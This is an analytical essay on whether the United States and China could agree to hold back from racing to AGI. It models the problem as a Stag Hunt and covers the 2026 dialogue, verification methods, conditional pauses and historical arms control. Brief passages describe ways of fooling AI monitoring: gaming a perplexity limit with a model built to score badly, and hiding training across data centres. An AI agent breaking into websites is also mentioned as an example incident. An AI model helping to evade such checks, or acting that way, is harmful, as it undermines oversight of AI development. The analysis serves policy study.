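| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
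| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two governments' accounts match in substance, but the difference in names is odd, because the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and the State Council did not use it the next day. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows that each government was willing to describe the deal in its own way. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found a more serious case in the accounts of the May summit. Both sides promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Washington presented it as a set of practical deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine.

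Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give the other. Analysts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA gave different examples of what might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

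Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Until then, even with a working telephone line, a government might fail to report an incident because nobody had told it about it.

The accounts of November are not fully consistent. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

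Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought minimal safeguards were good. When a reporter asked what the safeguards would be, he said the two leaders had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech iDNES.cz report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

A day later, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. If the leaders did make this commitment, only the US government has described it publicly.

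Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the formal dialogue was due to resume on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session by early December. Vietnam's Hà Nội Mới reported in *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* that neither had announced by then whether the incident channel was working. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen arguably met the November deadline, but it produced no public definition of an incident or a safeguard.

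### Which parts would an untrustworthy state refuse?

Kydd's condition gives a way to sort this record, by asking what each step would cost a state that intended to race.

| Step | Cost to a state that intends to race | Evidence of willingness to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about human control | None | Almost none |
| Holding a dialogue | Officials' time, and it may learn something useful | Very little |
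| Setting up an incident channel | Small, and it lowers the risk of accidental war | Very little |
| Keeping humans in major military decisions | None until the two sides define and check it | Very little |
| Reporting its own serious incidents | Exposes weaknesses and perhaps capabilities | Some |
| Slowing a leading project where the rival can see it | Loss of the lead it wants | Strong |

Nothing in the last two rows had happened in public by early December. The agreement should hardly change either government's estimate of the other's intentions, but it is still worth having because it may keep an accident from looking like an attack.

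Here is an example, with invented numbers, of the difference between having the channel and using it. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is trustworthy. It also thinks that a trustworthy Beijing would agree to the channel 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 90% of the time. When Beijing agrees, Washington's estimate rises to 51%.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a serious accident. Washington thinks a trustworthy Beijing would report it 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 15% of the time. If Washington initially saw a 50% chance that Beijing was trustworthy, a report would raise that to 80%. Silence would lower it to 32%, but only if Washington learned of the accident through monitoring. A vague definition of "incident" weakens this test, because a government that stayed silent can say the event did not qualify.

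The same reasoning applies to hostile statements. An American official who privately favoured joint restraint might still say "We must stay ahead" to satisfy voters, Congress or the technology industry. But in the RAND model a state always gains when its rival holds back, which gives it a reason to avoid talk that could frighten the rival into racing. Announcing a race is therefore slightly stronger evidence of intent than promising restraint, but much weaker evidence than a budget or a building site.

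Actions are also hard to interpret. Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, although this cost American companies sales. A government bent on dominance would do that, but so would one that wanted joint restraint and did not yet trust China.

The American companies' promises may prove more informative. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures cost money and may delay products, so if the companies carry them out and Beijing can see the results, they would suggest that Americans take the shared harm c seriously. They would not show that the United States would slow down for China's sake, since a racing state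 also wants its systems to work.

### Is China racing?

Bessent and many other American officials treat the race as a fact. They can point to the goal set in 2017, China's effort to build its own advanced chips, and how closely its laboratories follow the American ones. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

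Kydd's work gives this reading some theoretical support. Kydd argues that trustworthy states can often find a way to reassure each other, so a lasting conflict is a sign that at least one side may be untrustworthy. The argument is strongest where states have tried to reassure each other and failed. Washington and Beijing have barely tried costly signals over AGI, so their rivalry is not yet strong evidence that either is untrustworthy, and it would not show which one was.

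The opposite reading is that the race is largely an American idea. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence, and that American talk of one could bring it about. The AI Plus targets fit this view, because a country can reach them with ordinary AI. Official Chinese commentary on the September agreement fits it too. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), published by the state-run economic news site 中国经济网, called on both countries to give up zero-sum thinking and technology barriers. This commentary is weaker evidence, because such calls are easy to make and China would benefit if the barriers came down.

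Purchases are better evidence than editorials, but they can also be read either way. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under American licences, because China is trying to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A state that expected AGI to decide the contest within two years would probably buy every chip it could get, but one preparing for a ten-year contest might accept a delay now so that Washington could not cut off its supply later.

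China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it is also hard to tell whether it has chosen not to race or is unable to. If its own chips improve and it still holds back, that will be much stronger evidence of its intentions than its behaviour today.

Illustrative numbers for the running example can show how these readings lead to different estimates. Trustworthiness here is the chance that Beijing wants the stag, and trust is the chance that Beijing, if it does want the stag, trusts Washington enough to hold back.

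| Washington's view of China | Trustworthiness | Trust in Washington | Chance of Chinese restraint | Above 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to win | 30% | 40% | 12% | No |
| Racing to win, after American reassurance | 30% | 75% | 23% | No |
| Reacting to an American race | 85% | 40% | 34% | No |
| Reacting, after American reassurance | 85% | 75% | 64% | Yes |
| Pursuing adoption whatever Washington does | – | – | 85% | Yes |

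If China is racing to win, the chance that it holds back is at most 30%, even if it trusts Washington completely. To raise that chance further, Washington would have to change China's payoffs or persuade it that AGI is more dangerous than it thinks. If China is reacting to the United States, Washington should still not restrain itself yet, partly because of its own behaviour. A costly American signal could raise the estimated chance of Chinese restraint past the threshold, while another speech about staying ahead could lower it. If China has no plan to sprint for AGI, as in the last row, Washington could already hold back safely, at least until Chinese priorities changed.

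The evidence from 2026 does not settle which row is right. It counts somewhat against the most confident versions of both readings, since China wants to lead, but its policies mostly concern adoption. A government that assigns a 40% probability to "racing to win" and 60% to "reacting to an American race" would put the chance of Chinese restraint at about 25% today and about 47% after successful American reassurance. The second figure is a large improvement but still too low for unguarded restraint.

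Beijing has to make the same calculation about Washington, with less reassuring evidence. American leaders say openly that they intend to win. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators took the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing. An invitation meant to reassure may therefore have looked like an attempt to slow China down. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments acted more consistently with their stated aims. It also acknowledged that China had not published a clear agenda, so Washington has little to test.

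Beijing also has to judge how long any American intention will last, because a costly signal can reveal only what the present government wants. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but Trump had about two years left in office.

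## Checking that the rival complies

In the running example, a government unsure how to read its rival might put the chance that the rival will show restraint at 47% after the two exchange costly signals, which is below the 60% it needs. Inspections could close the gap, because they show what the rival is doing as well as what it wants others to believe. They are a form of verification, which is any process states use to assess each other's compliance with an agreement.

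### What verification has to do in a Stag Hunt

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state gains by cheating even if it fully trusts its rival to comply, so inspections must remove that gain. The RAND model is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the shared harm c is 10. A state that cheats unnoticed then gets a payoff of 72, compared with 70 for keeping the agreement. If the rival notices early and races too, the cheating state gets 60. Cheating therefore no longer brings a gain once the chance of early detection reaches about 17%. If c is only 5, a state has more to gain by cheating, and the chance has to reach 58%.

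In a Stag Hunt, a state that trusts its rival has nothing to gain by cheating, because racing alone is worth 62 and joint restraint is worth 70. Inspections only have to raise each state's confidence that its rival will comply above its threshold, and give warning in time to respond. Katzke and Futerman contrast inspections, which change only what each state knows, with commitment devices that change a state's payoffs, such as a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. They expect inspections to matter most at the start, with trust growing as each state sees the other keep its word.

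However, a government can't be sure that its rival also sees the situation as a Stag Hunt. If the rival thinks the risk of losing control of AGI is small, inspections have to deter it from cheating as well as reassure everyone else.

Early warning also makes restraint less dangerous. Suppose a restrained state has a 70% chance of catching a racing rival soon enough to join the race on even terms. Its expected payoff against such a rival rises from 38 to 46.4, and its threshold falls from 60% to 31%. The faster the rival could break out of the agreement, the earlier the warning must come.

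### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose a government is 50% confident that its rival is complying. Its inspectors catch 70% of violations and wrongly accuse 10% of compliant states. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 would comply and 50 would cheat. The inspectors would clear 45 of the compliant states and 15 of the cheaters. Of the 60 they clear, 45 are compliant, so a clean report raises the government's confidence to 75%. They would accuse 5 compliant states and 35 cheaters, so an accusation lowers its confidence to 5 in 40, or 12.5%.

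This is Bayes' rule. If b is the starting confidence, d the share of violations that inspectors catch and f the share of compliant states they accuse, then

confidence after a clean report = b(1 − f) / (b(1 − f) + (1 − b)(1 − d)).

A second, independent clean report raises confidence from 75% to 90%. One report is therefore enough to meet the 60% threshold in the running example, but two are needed to meet the 86% threshold that applies when AGI is ten years away on average and a lone racer earns 5.5 a round until then. A government that starts at 47% confidence reaches 73% after one clean report, while one that starts at 25% reaches 50% and needs a second report to reach 75%.

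These reports describe what the rival is doing now. A rival that wants to cooperate but doesn't yet trust the other side is still racing, and accurate inspectors will report that. Inspections can build confidence only once both sides have begun to hold back in some way.

False alarms do more damage than the 10% rate suggests. After an alarm has cut the government's confidence to 12.5%, three clean reports in a row raise it to 30%, 56% and then 79%, so it takes three to get back above 60% and a fourth to pass 86%. Over ten inspections, a state that never cheated would have a 65% chance of at least one false accusation. If its rival responded by racing, and it raced in turn, the mistake would lower both from 70 to 50.

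Inspectors can usually reduce false alarms only by letting more violations through. The table compares three standards, all starting from 50% confidence.

| Standard | Violations caught | Compliant states accused | Confidence after a clean report | Confidence after an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in ten inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 62% | 5% | 18% |
| Original example | 70% | 10% | 75% | 12.5% | 65% |
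| Strict | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% | 97% |

The lenient inspection is just good enough for a state with a confidence threshold of 60%, and it rarely leads to a quarrel. If the threshold is 86%, only the strict inspection is good enough in a single visit, and ten such visits would almost certainly lead to at least one false accusation. States that need less confidence can therefore use inspections that are less likely to wreck the agreement.

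False alarms also reduce the benefit of early warning. If they turn joint restraint into a joint race 10% of the time, the average payoff from holding back against a careful rival drops from 70 to 68, and the threshold rises from 31% to 38%. If they did so 40% of the time, the average payoff would be 62, no better than racing alone.

A government can limit the damage by inspecting again after an alarm. If it repeated the same inspection and found nothing, its confidence that the rival complies would rise only to 30%, so the follow-up has to be more thorough. If the second inspection caught 95% of violations and wrongly accused 2% of compliant states, a clean result would raise confidence to 74%. Arms control treaties sometimes allow this through challenge inspections, in which one party asks to see a particular site. Before that, a government could ask its first questions through an incident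 channel like the one Washington and Beijing have agreed on.

The 90% figure for two clean reports assumes that the inspections' errors are independent. If the second inspection would miss exactly the violations that the first missed, confidence stays at 75%. Using two different methods therefore usually raises confidence more than using the same method twice.

### What inspectors could check

Developers need data, algorithms and computer chips to build AI. Chips are the easiest to monitor because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

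*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, is the most detailed survey of the methods. It uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including fast progress in algorithms and military use of AI. The table combines the report's judgements with a newer account by its lead author, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026).

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
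|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | The rough size of data centres and their power supply | In use now |
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips a site holds and how they are connected | Could start soon, but too slow for frequent checks of millions of chips |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers' reports | What a team is working on | Could start soon, but too unreliable to support a high-stakes agreement alone |
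| Confidential computing on existing chips | Whether a model, its data or its code follow a rule | Usable now for commercial models, but not safe to rely on against a great power |
| Recording devices on data-centre networks | Whether training runs and other large computations follow a rule | Possibly months to build, with open questions about cost and scale |
| New monitoring functions inside chips | The same, closer to the computation | Several years |

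Confidential computing lets one party run an agreed program on another's private data and see only the result. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each side could inspect the code without having to reveal its data. He thinks this approach could already work at scale for companies and regulators. He would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it, because its designers never meant it to.

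For more sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states build and guard together. It would work as follows.

1. While a state trains a model, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix the data without revealing them.
2. The state later brings the data to the neutral centre, where the commitments prove that nobody has altered them.
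3. The rival's tests run on the data, and only the verdict leaves the building.
4. Both sides confirm that the centre has deleted the data.

The rival keeps the content of its tests secret as well, so that developers can't train a model just to pass them.

Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not verify rules for data-centre computations in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Baker is more cautious about the technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six layers of verification, but he argues that states could not verify such rules with confidence until researchers make significant progress on a list of technical problems.

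In April 2026, nine months after the Oxford report, Harack still thought that a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. That is soon enough if AGI is ten years away, but if it is two years away, the states would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies, visits and interviews when they most needed reassurance.

All these methods are better at confirming what a state declares than at ruling out undeclared activity. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but no number of visits proves that there isn't another one. Suppose inspections of declared sites were perfect, but half of all violations happened elsewhere. A clean report would raise confidence that the state is complying from 50% to 67%, and a hundred more clean reports would not raise it further. The limited world supply of advanced chips helps, because the more of them inspectors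 can account for, the smaller any hidden project has to be.

Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if a flawless verification system covered only 80% of its rival's computing hardware, and answer that it depends on the agreement's purpose. The Stag Hunt gives a partial answer. The remaining 20% matters mainly if a project of that size could overtake the restrained state before anyone noticed.

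Past agreements also left some doubt about compliance. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Secretary of State George Shultz testified the following year that verification is never absolute, but that the treaty's successive layers of procedures made it effective.

### What inspections give away

States have agreed to few inspections, even though inspections could expose cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors learn too much. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack it.

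In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

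Without this trade-off between transparency and security, the model always allows an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state that might arm can be transparent enough that its rival would be sure to detect cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different periods.

- Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991 because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but its secrecy helped to convince others that it had not.
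- Between the world wars, France wanted thorough inspections to be sure of Germany's military inferiority, while Britain feared they would expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the rare cases where the risk to their secrets seemed mild.

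The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitors can miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen, so it leaves out the harm that false alarms cause in real inspections.

Their model is also harsher than a Stag Hunt in one respect, since it assumes that the first state wants to arm. Two states that both prefer joint restraint need less monitoring, because they only have to reassure each other. But exposure is just as dangerous for them, as the running example shows. Suppose inspections teach each state enough about the other's research to raise a lone racer's chance of reaching AGI first from 70% to 80%. Racing alone is then worth 68 instead of 62, restraint alone is worth 32 instead of 38, and the threshold rises from 60% to 90%. A clean report that raises the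 government's confidence from 50% to 75% would leave it further from the threshold than before, and it would need two clean reports to reach 90%. If inspections raised the lone racer's chance above about 83%, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

How much inspectors learn depends on what they inspect. Harack and colleagues think that inspectors walking through a data centre would see little besides the building, machines and cables they came to check. They advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive military equipment, so that a later inspection of one does not expose the other. Checks on algorithms and training data would reveal far more, so it matters a great deal whether confidential computing can be made secure.

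### Which technologies states have managed to control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors would see beyond what they came to check. Having both civilian and military uses can't explain the difference by itself, because nearly every technology has both.

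They classified 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, and compared the agreements that states had reached.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles, where states could choose among several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft, where states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology, where states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons, where agreements nearly always failed |

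Nuclear technology is the most instructive case for AI. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so states could not verify peaceful use from a distance. They let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because a tour of a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's army or the rest of its industry. In 1967, West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union they were not building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack.

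Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell of the table the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They extend the argument to AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that an IAEA for AI would fail because inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data that matter to whole economies and armed forces.

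They propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. Governments have created such differences before. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets looked alike until planners put the missiles in underground silos and kept the rockets above ground. Marking military AI might help limit AI weapons, but it would do less to reveal a race to AGI, since a reckless project could be entirely civilian.

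Harack and colleagues reply that *Dual Use Deception* reached its pessimistic conclusion without considering methods that check data without revealing them. These methods would make close inspection less dangerous, though outsiders would still find it just as hard to tell military AI from civilian AI. AI would then be more like nuclear technology, in that detection would be a severe problem but states could solve it by letting inspectors in. Whether AI stays in the dead zone therefore depends partly on engineering that is still unfinished.

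### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they make an exception for ASI. A project to build it would need the largest data centres in the world, which satellites can see, and the economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. The project would therefore be easy to distinguish and have few other uses, which is the most favourable combination in the table. They concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could split training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed.

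Google has already trained a version of its Gemini model across several data centres, and Harack and colleagues assume that other developers will be able to do the same with little loss of efficiency. Nobody knows how much computing ASI would need, but algorithms have improved quickly. If the computing required for a given capability halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 25,000 in two years, and an agreement that covered only sites with more than 30,000 chips would no longer cover it.

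Large data centres have also become too common to be suspicious. In mid-2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips to train. Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so a project with 50,000 of them would have used about 1.3% of that year's shipments. Companies have kept building data centres since then, mostly for commercial reasons.

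The claim that an ASI project would be separate from the economy has held up less well. The companies closest to AGI sell general-purpose models to the public and develop the next ones with the same staff, methods and chips. A system built for customers could turn out to be a large step towards ASI. Newer models also do more of their computing after training, while working on a problem, so a single enormous training run is a less reliable sign of a dangerous project than it was when Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024.

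They also have an argument that does not depend on what a project looks like. They expect states to accept inspections that expose some of their secrets, because a race to ASI would be so dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise, because they think an agreement is possible only if a state that cheated could neither keep its lead secret for long nor gain a massive advantage from it. A technology that let its first owner disarm everyone else would fail that test. The danger alone does not show which side is right, because higher stakes in a Stag Hunt can either raise or lower the confidence threshold.

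The original claim still holds in one respect, since a great power could not easily hide the overall scale of its AI industry. Knowing that scale would be enough to monitor a ban on all very large computing projects, but such a ban would also stop much commercial development. Inspectors would need to know what a project was for to monitor a ban on ASI alone, and how developers were managing AGI's risks to monitor an agreement to build it carefully, like the one in the RAND model. Under either of these narrower agreements, a satellite image of a new data centre is about equally likely whether the rival is complying or cheating, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change a government's confidence that the rival is complying.

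## Holding back in steps that limit the loss

If inspections don't give a government enough confidence in its rival, it can still look for a way to hold back that limits its loss if the rival races. In the running example, joint racing is worth 50 and restraint alone 38, so a state loses 12 by holding back while its rival races. The 60% threshold assumes that the state risks all 12 at once. It could instead promise to restrain only if the rival does, sign an agreement that takes effect only when the rival signs too, or risk a small part of the 12 at a time.

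### Promising to restrain if the rival does

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if, and only if, the other side does. If the rival believes the promise and knows that it can't race unnoticed, it can no longer get the payoff for racing alone. It has to choose between joint restraint, worth 70, and joint racing, worth 50, so it holds back. This would work even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, for the same reason that early detection can deter cheating there.

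If both states make this promise, each may wait for the other to restrain first. Both keep their word if both restrain, but also if both race, so the promises alone do not ensure restraint. Either one state has to restrain first, which leaves it exposed until the other responds, or both have to start on an agreed date.

Anthropic has already made a promise of this kind. In the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that it expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They add that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic's promise specifies none of these. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

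A plainer statement might reveal more. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. The same question separates a Stag Hunt from a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if China paused too.

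Conditional promises can also spread racing. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This protects OpenAI from being the only careful developer. But if every developer had such a rule, one careless company could free all the others to drop their precautions.

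### A contract that waits for enough signatures

An assurance contract solves the problem of who goes first because it binds all the parties at once, and only after enough of them have signed. Fundraisers use the same idea when they collect pledges and return the money if the total falls short.

In the running example, two states could sign such a contract without risk. If the rival signs, a state gets 70 by signing and 50 by refusing. If the rival refuses, both race, and the state gets 50 whether or not it signed. A state therefore does at least as well by signing, however little it trusts its rival, so its confidence threshold is zero.

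This holds only if the contract is binding. Courts can enforce a contract between companies, but no court can make the United States or China stop a project. If the states can break the contract, they are still in the original Stag Hunt after signing it. A state that meant to race would also sign, so a signature would be no better evidence of a state's intentions than the promises that Aumann criticised.

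Signing may also make a leader look weak at home. If this lowers the government's payoff by 2, whether or not the contract takes effect, signing is worthwhile only if the government is at least 10% confident that its rival will sign. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays the signatories if too few others join. For an AGI agreement, the organiser would probably have to be a third country.

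The drafters also have to decide how many developers must sign before the contract takes effect. Favaro and Clark think a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. If five developers must all sign, and each is 90% likely to do so independently of the others, the contract has only a 59% chance of taking effect. A smaller quorum is easier to reach but leaves the signatories bound while a developer outside the contract is still racing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and almost 30 years later it still hadn't taken effect.

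### Dividing the risk into four

States with no court to enforce a contract can hold back in small reciprocal steps. For example, they could divide restraint into four equal steps, with each state taking the next step only if the other has matched the last one.

If the payoffs divide equally too, each state gets 17.5 from a step if both take it and 12.5 if neither does. A state that takes a step alone gets 9.5, and its rival gets 15.5. If the rival cheats at the first step, the restrained state therefore loses 3 instead of 12, then races on even terms for the remaining steps.

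| When the rival starts racing | Payoff of the state that was holding back | Compared with racing from the start (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 47 | −3 |
| Step 2 | 52 | +2 |
| Step 3 | 57 | +7 |
| Step 4 | 62 | +12 |
| Never | 70 | +20 |

After one successful step, a state has already gained something from joint restraint, so even if its rival then cheats, it does better than if both had raced all along.

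Smaller stakes alone don't make any step a better bet. Judged in isolation, each one has the same 60% threshold as the whole, because its gains shrink along with its losses. The improvement comes from being able to stop. Suppose the rival will either match every step or race throughout. If it races throughout, taking the first step costs 3. If it matches, a state that takes all the steps gets 70. A state that races from the start gets 15.5 for the first step and 12.5 for each of the others, or 53. Cooperation therefore gains 17 against a matching rival, and the threshold is 3 / (3 + 17), or 15%. With n equal steps, it is

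k = g / (n × c),

which gives 30% for two steps and 6% for ten.

The 25% chance of Chinese restraint in the earlier illustration is much too low to justify full restraint, but it is high enough to justify the first of four steps.

An untrustworthy rival may do better by waiting to cheat. If it expects a harm of only 10, it would get 63 over the four steps by cheating at the first, 70 by never cheating and 70.5 by cheating at the last. It therefore matches three steps and cheats at the fourth. Its victim still gets 62, far more than the 38 it would have got by restraining all at once. But the victim learns little from the first three steps, since trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals would both take them, and taking the fourth again requires 60% confidence.

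If the cautious state plans to refuse the last step for that reason, an untrustworthy rival that foresees this will cheat at the third step instead. The same reasoning can then make cooperation fail at each earlier step, back to the first. To prevent this, states need a way to punish late defection.

Each state must also see what the other has done before taking the next step. If a violation goes unnoticed for two steps, the other state loses 6 instead of 3.

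### When the loss comes all at once

These calculations assume that a quarter of the restraint brings a quarter of the loss. In the RAND model, the 12 arises because the lone restrainer's chance of being first falls from 50% to 30%, so each of four equal steps would have to lower that chance by five percentage points. That is plausible if progress is steady and a state that detects cheating can quickly return to full speed.

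A sudden jump to AGI would break the assumption. Suppose the first three steps cover ordinary systems and hardly affect who is first, while the fourth covers systems that can build their own successors. Nearly all of the 12 then depends on the fourth step, and the threshold returns to 60%. If a rival's cheating at that step could cut the restrained state's chance of being first to 10%, the gain from racing would be 24, more than the shared harm of 20, and the states would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

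Favaro and Clark describe one possible future in which AI systems design their own successors and the pace of progress depends only on computing power. Some signs point in that direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models. Anthropic withheld the most important data from the public version. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

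Faster progress increases the loss from holding back, even if there is no jump. When the pace doubles, a month of holding back gives up twice as much progress, so a step that would have meant a loss of 3 when two governments agreed to it might mean a loss of 6 by the time they took it.

They could avoid this by defining the steps by what AI systems can do instead of by dates. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as base models improve.

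Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training. Developers could also game it, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly on ordinary text. A state could then appear to match its rival's steps while still racing.

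### Biological weapons after 1969

For about two decades, the United States held back from biological weapons without knowing that it was doing so alone. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). The American programme included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

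On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons", without waiting for a Soviet promise. He added toxins the following February, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but kept researching defences, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

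Nixon's decision required a real sacrifice, but it failed to reassure the people who most needed to believe it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the announcement. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

The gap between the two arsenals did not ruin the United States, mainly because the country did not rely on biological weapons for its safety. Its nuclear forces could already deter a biological attack. Biological weapons were also hard to use, and the Nixon administration cited their unpredictability as one reason for giving them up. Defensive research preserved some of the expertise the country would have needed to start again. In terms of the running example, S was only slightly below P. If restraint alone were worth 49 instead of 38, the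 threshold would fall from 60% to 11%.

The United States was also lucky. It did not detect the violation in time to respond, and a war or a larger accident could have made the Soviet weapons matter a great deal.

The case is encouraging for AGI only if something else would protect a state that fell behind. If nuclear weapons could still deter a rival that had AGI, a state that held back alone might survive, as one did after 1969. If ASI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Katzke and Futerman assume, that state would have no other protection.

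### The matching cuts of 1991

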